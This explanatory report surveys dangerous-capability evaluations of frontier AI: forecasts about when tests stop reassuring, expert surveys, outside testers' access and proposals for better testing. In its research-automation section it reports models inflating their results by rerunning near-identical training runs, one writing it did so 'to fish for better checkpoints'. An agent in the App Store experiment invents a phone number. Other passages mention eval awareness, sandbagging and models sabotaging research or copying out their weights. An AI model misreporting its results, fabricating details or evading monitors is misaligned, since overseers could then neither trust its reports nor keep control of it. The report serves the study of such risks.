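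These forecasts all depend on one model of how AI progress works, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. They also measure only how long the danger is delayed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer from theft for as long as the company keeps it, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days. The public will gain little beyond that delay if the security work fails.

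### When the repair spoils the test

Developers can also lose the ability to tell whether a fix has worked. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave better in situations that might lead them to do something wrong. Training directly on cases like those in a test of this behavior improved scores on that test, but not results on separate audits.

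If a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation and the developer trains it on the 10 that a test covers, it may get a perfect score and still misbehave in the other 90. The developer also can no longer use those 10 as a sample to estimate how the model behaves in general, because the results now show only how well it learned them.

Other kinds of training in the study worked better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from the task in the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Repair therefore spoils a test mainly when the training resembles the test more closely than the situations that matter.

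The obvious precaution is to keep some tests out of training. Even then, a developer who tries 20 training methods and picks the one that scores best on those tests has used them to choose the model, so part of that score may be luck. Testers also need cases that nobody has used to train or choose the model, and that the model doesn't recognize as tests.

OpenAI has this problem with the test it built after the Hugging Face incident. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on that test is more reassuring if the model wasn't trained on anything similar.

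Filters can have the same problem. If a developer trains a classifier on every jailbreak its testers have found, the classifier will do well against those jailbreaks, but the developer will need new testers with new ideas to find out whether it stops any others.

### Is it worth finding a danger that nobody can fix?

Developers can act on a finding without knowing how to fix the model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. Test results made those decisions easier to justify to customers and investors. Researchers can also use findings to decide where to focus their work. Anthropic built filters for biology and hacking because its tests and experts had found dangerous abilities in those areas.

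Findings can also persuade governments to prepare. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. This will take time, so governments need evidence of a hazard well before they need the tools.

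*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and testing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." A company that wanted to continue would then have to find a fix. But officials would need tests to show when a model had crossed a threshold and when its safeguards had improved enough. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, because officials could enforce that limit without measuring what a model can do.

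One argument against finding hazards without fixing them is that it gives false comfort. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages, and a reader could easily mistake that much testing for protection. A developer can make a similar mistake by waiting for a test result before it starts building safeguards. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to build the fix. Anthropic faced this problem in its November pause, when it had models ready to launch before it had good enough filters for them. It could still hold the models back, which would have been impossible if it had already published their weights.

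Published findings can also guide people who want to misuse a model by showing them which model is most helpful, which steps it can help with and which safeguards have failed. When Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, it also told those attackers that the weights were worth stealing. Most of them could probably have guessed this, so such a general warning does little harm, but a list of the exact laboratory problems a model had solved would do more.

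Software researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details once a patch is available. But if a model can help someone make a biological virus, there may never be a patch, or a date after which the details are safe to publish.

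## How soon do tests stop giving reassurance?

Safeguards take time to build, so developers need to know roughly how long they can keep relying on models failing dangerous-capability tests. People have been predicting the end of this inability argument since at least 2024, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### Two early predictions

In 2024 Luca Righetti wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if a model fails biology tests, it is probably safe, but if it passes, people can still reasonably doubt that it is dangerous, because even the hardest test is much easier than making a weapon. Developers therefore respond to a pass by writing a harder test. Righetti thought that "as soon as 2025 or 2026" models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test built by then, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

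This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who argue that a model's failure on a test proves little. But they worry about testers who don't get the best out of a model, whereas Righetti asks what a result would show if testers did.

One of Righetti's examples of a reassuring result quickly went out of date. In July 2024, the research organization FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a benchmark on which models were well below the level of a PhD researcher at troubleshooting laboratory instructions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in such instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

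Righetti's broader forecast was also close. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the average expert on some biology tests, though not the best people on all of them. Anthropic had by then described its "zone of ambiguity", which closely matched what Righetti had expected.

Righetti wanted people to agree in advance on a test that would settle the matter. Ideally, non-experts would each get $50,000 and three months to make a fairly harmless virus, buying their own equipment and getting past suppliers' checks. Half would have AI mentors and half only the internet. The 2025 laboratory trial supplied the equipment, and most participants still failed. Righetti also wondered what success rate ought to alarm people, 5% or 50%. In the 2025 trial, about 5% of participants with AI models succeeded, compared with nearly 7% of those without.

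In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In biology, they failed within months, when Anthropic couldn't rule out in May that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. About a year after the prediction, OpenAI couldn't rule out the same need for GPT-5.3-Codex because of its hacking ability. Shlegeris was too early about AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic still argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to automate that work, and METR agreed.

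Others doubted that anyone was ready. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers would have to move from arguing that a model can't do dangerous things to arguing that it can't do them under close watch. He thought the field was "not at all" prepared to test that. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI institute, had written in August 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Developers have since made more progress on filters than Chan's remark might suggest. But Anthropic's pause in November 2026, when it had new models and no filters good enough for them, suggests that Irving's warning still applies to the strongest models.

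### What biologists expected of the models

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a more systematic record. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

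Most participants expected models to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The experts' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late for an ability they thought would make an epidemic five times as likely.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place, which removes almost 90% of the added risk. The first safeguard was a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private and guard the models against jailbreaks. The second was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate is encouraging only if both are adopted, and companies still publish the weights of strong models.

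It isn't clear how literally to take the jump to 1.5%. The institute ran another survey after o3's result, with different people and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and the median risk was again 0.3%. The new respondents may have thought the test mattered less, or the first group may have pictured a world in which models that good at virology questions were also much better at everything else.

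### What they expected of novices

That second survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was about the laboratory trial. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

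| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time most people expected too much of the models. The trial had too few successes to rule out that models more than double a novice's chances, as the overall medians imply. But its results are much harder to reconcile with the forecast success rate of 27%, because the 95% confidence interval for people with models goes up to only about 13%.

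The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they thought beginners would do well even without AI. They expected models to raise success only from 30% to 40%, a smaller relative improvement than the superforecasters expected. People who do this work every day may forget how much they had to learn first. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups could be partly due to chance.

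Learning the result didn't change people's minds much. Of the 65 who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

Respondents don't expect that soon. Their median forecast for people with models is 7% if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may now be overcorrecting. Half of them forecast between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, equivalent to about five people in a group of 77, but newer models may avoid many of the 2025 models' errors.

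### Too slow on benchmarks, too fast in the laboratory

The same field of experts underestimated how quickly models would master virology questions and overestimated how much the models would help a beginner grow a virus. Both mistakes make sense if test scores rise much faster than practical usefulness.

Biology benchmarks, like those for AI research, favor questions with clear answers, and developers can improve scores on such questions quickly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers also often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by what people can do. When the three gave models real tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, and judged the results as they would a colleague's, the best models scored 65% on average.

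A laboratory project also has several stages, and failure at any of them stops it. Suppose there are three equally hard stages and a novice has a 40% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, close to what the trial found. For models to raise that to 27%, they would have to raise the chance at every stage to about 65%. If they helped that much with only one stage, the chance of finishing would be about 10%. A forecaster who pictured a chatbot giving excellent advice on one difficult stage could easily overestimate how many people would finish.

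This gap between scores and usefulness could close suddenly, though. If models already help with two of three stages and a new model helps with the third, the success rate could rise much more than it did with the earlier improvements. Slow practical progress up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

### Where the inability argument stands now

By December 2026, the answer depends on the domain:

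| Domain | Can developers still argue that their best models are unable? | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No | Successful attacks in tests and on real software |
| Known biological agents | No, at least at Anthropic | Expert judgment and high test scores |
| Novel biological agents | Yes, with some uncertainty | The judgment of a small number of specialists |
| Automated AI research | Yes for replacing researchers, no longer for doubling the pace | Failures at open-ended research; measurements of progress inside Anthropic |

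In hacking, developers have openly stopped arguing that their models are too weak to be dangerous. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use the model to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Together, the filters for all restricted subjects came on in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic used the same reasoning for the model's successor, Fable 5.2, writing in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer the model to everyone because of its cyber and biology safeguards.

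Filters don't help with models that anyone can download. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from patches that hadn't yet reached users. If the gap stays the same, an ability that developers put behind filters will be available without them 6 to 7 months later.

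Judgments about known biological agents have become firmer. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. No published laboratory trial has confirmed this for a model that recent, so the judgment could be wrong. That month the company also said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This suggests that some trained people find the models useful for such work, but it isn't evidence about novices.

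Novel agents are the clearest case where a developer can still argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 can't stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The outside reviewers agreed but criticized how few specialists the conclusion depended on. If two or three more experts tested the same model and disagreed, the argument could fail.

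### Can agents do research on their own?

The best evidence that models still fall short in automated AI research comes from asking them to do a whole project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published them. They gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

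They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas were similar to the researchers' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their usage budget.

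The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later criticized. Over many rounds, the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers quickly. But because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

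Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and that didn't happen. Once again, people had underestimated how well agents would do the part of the work that a computer can check.

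*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, SDPO, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real progress.

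Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misrepresentation, so whether models do this may depend on the task. Using an agent saves much less time if someone has to check every result for this kind of inflation.

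Two newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper still didn't match it, which suggests that finding the right idea wasn't the only difficulty. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but noted that these models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Both studies provide limited evidence. Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the question their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. However, a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Epoch compared its agents with a single published success, which is a demanding standard because many human projects fail too. By December, developers had released stronger models than those in the main experiments.

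### How agents that fail at research can still speed it up

These failures can look inconsistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But agents don't need to complete whole projects to have that effect. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, then:

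overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Doing that same half of the work a thousand times as fast would add almost nothing. To speed up the whole job tenfold, AI would have to do about 91% of the work at the hundredfold rate. So agents that are excellent engineers but poor researchers could double the overall speed, but they probably couldn't increase it much more than that.

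Kapoor and Narayanan expect that remaining part to hold progress back. They acknowledge that they are known for this position and that it could influence their research, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. They also don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If developers can get most of that progress by letting agents optimize measurable targets, the failures in these two studies matter less.

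### Forecasts that changed within months

Predictions about automated research have been unstable. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast felt "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November, METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours.

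It is unclear whether Cotra was right the first time, because METR had switched in the meantime to a new suite of harder, more open-ended tasks, and nobody knows what the same models would have scored on an adequate supply of the old kind. Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build tasks that could measure models through the end of the year, but METR partly succeeded.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would remain meaningful. Most jobs are collections of tasks shorter than a year, which a manager can divide among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them might make progress on much larger projects, with some planning and others carrying out the pieces. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a project well can itself take months. But if it worked even fairly well, a test of how long one agent can work alone would no longer be a good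 guide to what a company could do with thousands of agents.

In February, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. She thought it much more likely to take three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out sooner. This matters for the inability argument despite the low probability, because a developer could no longer cite the trend as evidence that the danger was years away.

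METR's November findings moved other forecasters further. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. In August, the member who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They had calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of their scenario.

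A change that large after one report deserves some caution. METR's range for the true acceleration was wide, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence. The studies of open-ended research are also a reason to doubt that AI will automate the remaining work so quickly.

### Passing a test, crossing a threshold and causing harm

People who disagree about when tests stop giving reassurance are often dating different events. For known biological agents, a model matched the best team of virologists on a benchmark in April 2025. A month later, Anthropic couldn't rule out that another model had crossed its threshold. The company didn't say that a model definitely had the ability until September 2026. Among forecasters who knew the laboratory results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.2%, including accidents unrelated to AI. Someone could accept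 all of these facts and say either that the tests stopped giving reassurance in 2025 or that the danger remains small.

Shlegeris was predicting when developers would no longer be able to argue that tests rule out danger. Righetti was mainly concerned with whether anyone would have convincing evidence of danger by then. Developers could lose that argument long before such evidence exists, because a test can stop ruling out a danger without showing that it exists. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos 5.1 in a different domain, the manipulation of public opinion. A version of the model without refusals scored in the range the company associates with its threshold. But the test was apparently saturated and used simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

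Companies set different thresholds, which makes their conclusions hard to compare. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind lists both of its thresholds for AI research as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold, and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman researchers in 2027. These statements concern different companies, different levels of ability and, in FutureSearch's case, whether a company will report a crossing, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

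A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the definitions for both automated AI research and novel weapons. There can be good reasons for such changes. The old definitions, for example, were hard to apply. But a forecast of when a model will cross a threshold is hard to score if the threshold changes before the forecast date.

Harm is the hardest of these to put a date on. Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI's data showed no rise in cyber incidents since the release of Fable 5, even though hacking is the domain where models' abilities are least in doubt. The filters may be working, defenders may be benefiting from the same models, or attackers may need longer to adopt new tools. Four months is also a short time, since victims may not discover or report a break-in until much later. The flat count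 therefore gives some reassurance about the summer of 2026, but little about the period after open-weight models catch up.

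## Why do experts disagree about the value of evaluations?

Nearly all experts think developers should run dangerous-capability evaluations. They disagree about how much to rely on the results and whether testing deserves more money and attention than other ways of reducing the danger.

### What surveys of experts have found

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found the clearest agreement in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, and 51 of the experts replied. Of those, 98% agreed that companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and nobody disagreed.

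But these experts agreed with almost everything on the list. The average item had 85% support, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Nobody had to choose between testing and something else, or say what a company should do after a bad result. More of them disagreed with some practices that might slow a company down or expose it to its rivals. About 16% disagreed with avoiding jumps in capability, for example, and 15% with letting other companies scrutinize a company's work.

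*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 researchers to rate areas of technical research from a list of 105. They rated how much solving an area's main problems would reduce severe harm, and how much progress $10 million over two years would bring. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved evaluating dangerous capabilities. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.2, and tests of hacking ability scored 19.1.

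Only three people rated the weapons tests, though. If one of them had rated the tests' importance two points lower, the score would have been 17.3. O'Brien and colleagues also encouraged researchers to rate only areas they knew, so people who work on evaluations probably supplied many of the ratings for evaluations. Because the question was about solving an area's problems, a high score means that better tests would be valuable, even if the rater thinks today's tests are poor.

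Evaluations do less well when the alternatives include politics. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders*, attendees at a meeting on threats to human survival chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which presumably includes most work on evaluations, and it came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were near the top. The attendees may have thought testing was useful but already had enough resources. Those who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that current evaluation practices are "necessary but insufficient".

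Commenters on the survey complained that the organizers had invited mostly people with similar views. One listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and academic machine-learning researchers among the groups that think differently. Those groups include some of the strongest critics of evaluations.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Standards for top-tier red-teaming, covering companies' infrastructure as well as their models, ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced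 the recommendations.

International statements have become more cautious about what tests can do. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, listed better tests as a research priority. A similar group that met in May 2026 still treated evaluations as a key part of managing AI risk, and thought improving them could be critical within months. But it concluded that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful ability, and it gave more attention to preparing society for failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may waste effort if they act early and may be too late if they wait for proof.

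None of these surveys measured how much experts think today's tests reduce the danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, included no question about how well any countermeasure works. Individual researchers' published arguments are a better guide to why experts disagree.

### Keep testing, and test better

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research compares evaluations to testing in a pandemic. A Covid test tells people who should stay at home, even though it doesn't cure anybody. Evaluations likewise give developers, lawmakers and the public information they need to make decisions, although Hobbhahn writes in *A starter guide for Evals* that they "are not sufficient". National bodies such as the UK's AISI similarly run tests while trying to improve them.

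The best argument for this position is that testers find faults in their tests by running them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes noticing that in 1% or 2% of cases, a model's output included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo then began checking all its evaluations for such remarks. It found that they were more common in OpenAI's o3, and that some training meant to improve the model's behavior had at least doubled their frequency. AISI also learned from running tests that its usual token budgets were too small for newer models.

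However, testers who discover that a test is unreliable still have to fix it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a serious shortage of good assessments and note that small changes in a prompt can alter the results. Better science will help only if testers can fix such problems faster than new models create them.

Testers also depend on the companies they test. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios, so testers "have to stay on their good side." He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. Ziosi and colleagues point to a similar problem in early audits of AI systems. In many audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results.

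Several proposed remedies could make auditors more independent of AI companies. Governments could pay for audits, or companies could pay into a common fund. A regulator could keep a list of approved auditors and rotate them, so that none gets too close to one company. Auditors could also have a legal right to publish critical findings.

### What outside testers could find with more access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers, each including everything in the one before. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and the levels are an attempt to define it.

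| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers can do with the model | Question it and read its chain of thought, with refusals and filters removed; try versions from earlier in training | Train it on their own data; see the probability it gave each token; see how its filters respond | Examine and change its internal activity; choose what further training rewards; test its filters separately |
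| What the developer tells them | Main points about training topics, internal results and safeguards | Detailed testing methods and model settings | Full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
| Working days | At least 20 | At least 20 | More than 20 |
| What they could detect | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Abilities that prompting misses; subtler weaknesses in safeguards | Hidden behavior, possibly including sandbagging |

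The token probabilities at Level 2 help with rare answers. Suppose that a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

With token probabilities, the tester can feed the model that answer and calculate its chance directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

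The tester must already know the answer, and the model could give the same advice in many other wordings. This method is therefore better at measuring how likely a known danger is than at finding an unknown one.

Level 2 access also allows further training, which can draw out abilities that prompting misses. Level 3 adds access to the model's internal activity, where researchers have found signs of behavior that the model's answers didn't reveal. This evidence comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside testers having this much access to a closed model.

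Greater access also creates risks. Someone who can see token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and Level 3 might let a tester reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, and borrowing other precautions from industries that already have outside inspectors. They conclude that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. But a leak that helps someone misuse a dangerous model would harm a company more than most leaks in other industries, so Level 3 is harder to justify until someone has tried it safely.

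Time and access can partly substitute for each other. For example, token probabilities let testers reach a reliable result with fewer attempts. But hundreds of pages of internal reports are useless to testers who have no time to read them. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the 20 working days that the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Axios reports that testers also often share a single connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit. Even Level 1 would therefore be an improvement for some testers.

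### Make the tests much harder

Luca Righetti, writing on Planned Obsolescence, was less worried about access than about the cycle in which a model passes a test, skeptics doubt the result and developers write a harder one. He wants to design tests by starting with the decisions they would inform. Locking down a model's weights or pausing development hurts the company and everyone who would have benefited from the model, so a test has to convince people who don't already believe in the danger to justify either step. Righetti therefore wants companies, governments and experts to agree in advance on tests realistic enough to settle the question. Without such an agreement, the cutoff for concern can look arbitrary. In an early OpenAI study of biological risk, for instance, researchers treated an expert's score of 8 out of 10 for a participant's written answer as a sign of increased concern,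 but acknowledged that setting a cutoff was difficult.

His preferred test is the virus-making trial with $50,000 for each amateur. To make it safer, he suggests using a defective virus that would cause mild symptoms at worst and having an expert watch who could step in. A trusted team working with law enforcement could do the most dangerous steps separately, such as trying to get past the checks on synthetic DNA orders.

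In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of people without AI models succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each of the two groups. If each participant had a budget of $50,000, those budgets alone would total about $32 million, and the trial would cover only one kind of threat.

Righetti's case is strongest for measures that impose a heavy burden. Anthropic didn't need a conclusive trial before adding filters to Claude Opus 4, because it thought the burden was reasonable. A government that wanted to stop a company from training its next model would need much better evidence, and existing test results might not persuade a legislature or a court.

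### Don't let tests carry the safety argument

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI doubt that any test could provide that kind of certainty about safety, because nobody can show that testers have drawn out everything a model can do. In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that they have thought of all the important threats. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would have to halt development, just as it would if a test had found an unacceptable danger.

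MIRI's rule would reverse the burden of proof. At present, a developer can usually continue unless somebody finds a problem. Under the rule, not knowing whether there is a problem would also be a reason to stop.

Other researchers now share some of MIRI's doubts. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how far anyone can rely on capability tests in managing AI risk. They point out that these tests measure what a model can do, not how likely or severe harm would be, and that developers have little guidance on how to estimate either from the test results.

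The obvious objection to MIRI's rule is that almost no advanced model would satisfy it. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule might amount to a ban on further progress. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would accept that, but people who think the risk is small or the benefits of AI are urgent probably wouldn't.

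It would also be hard to do without capability tests. If a developer argues that its monitors would catch any misbehavior, instead of arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that the model can't evade the monitors. That is still a claim about what the model can't do. It may be easier to check because it is narrower, but sandbagging and weak elicitation could still make the result misleading.

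### Study what happens in the real world

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think benchmarks reveal too little about what happens when people use AI in real settings. A benchmark can overstate a model's ability when developers have trained it on similar tasks, or understate it when, for example, an agent fails a task because it can't get past a CAPTCHA that a person could solve in seconds.

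In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three AISI researchers, recommend adding a different kind of test, in which an agent gets one long, messy task, usually in the real world. People can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then study the record of what the agent did, instead of only giving it a score.

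In their first experiment, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review. It succeeded, and needed only one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for the review process. The attempt cost about $1,000, but the agent spent nearly all of that checking whether Apple had finished its review. Writing the app, which is the only part an ordinary coding benchmark would have tested, cost $25.

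Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, and warned that app stores should prepare for floods of spam. They see this kind of early warning as the main benefit for governments. An ability that now requires plenty of money and some human help may soon be cheap and common.

The setting matters for severe risks as well. Suppose that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. If 100 people try, that means one more successful attack on average. If only ten try, or if suppliers turn away nine in every ten, it means a tenth of one. The model would get the same score on a capability test in each case. (These figures are invented.)

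Nobody can test an agent on a real bioweapons project to see how far it gets. Studying how people use a model after release has a similar limit, because even a single disaster could be unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that reporting on model use and the resulting harm is mostly voluntary and inconsistent.

A single attempt is also weak evidence about reliability. After one success in one try, the true success rate could be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their method can't rank models and is hard for others to repeat. They want researchers to publish their records, costs and every human intervention. They present the method as an addition to benchmarks, and it is most useful for finding out whether something has become possible.

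### Test before the model is finished

Most of these proposals leave open when testing should happen. Hobbhahn supports evaluations but thinks it is a mistake to wait until just before release to run them. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in the post that Axios quoted.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists several ways a model could cause harm before public deployment. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it in secret, or it could pursue aims of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. Testing a model after the company has started using it cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

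The gap between first use and release could also be long. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first. Apollo Research adds in its summary of the report that companies may never release some of these systems, because a system that speeds up their own research may be worth more to them if they keep it secret. OpenAI didn't plan to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that required testing only before release wouldn't have applied to it.

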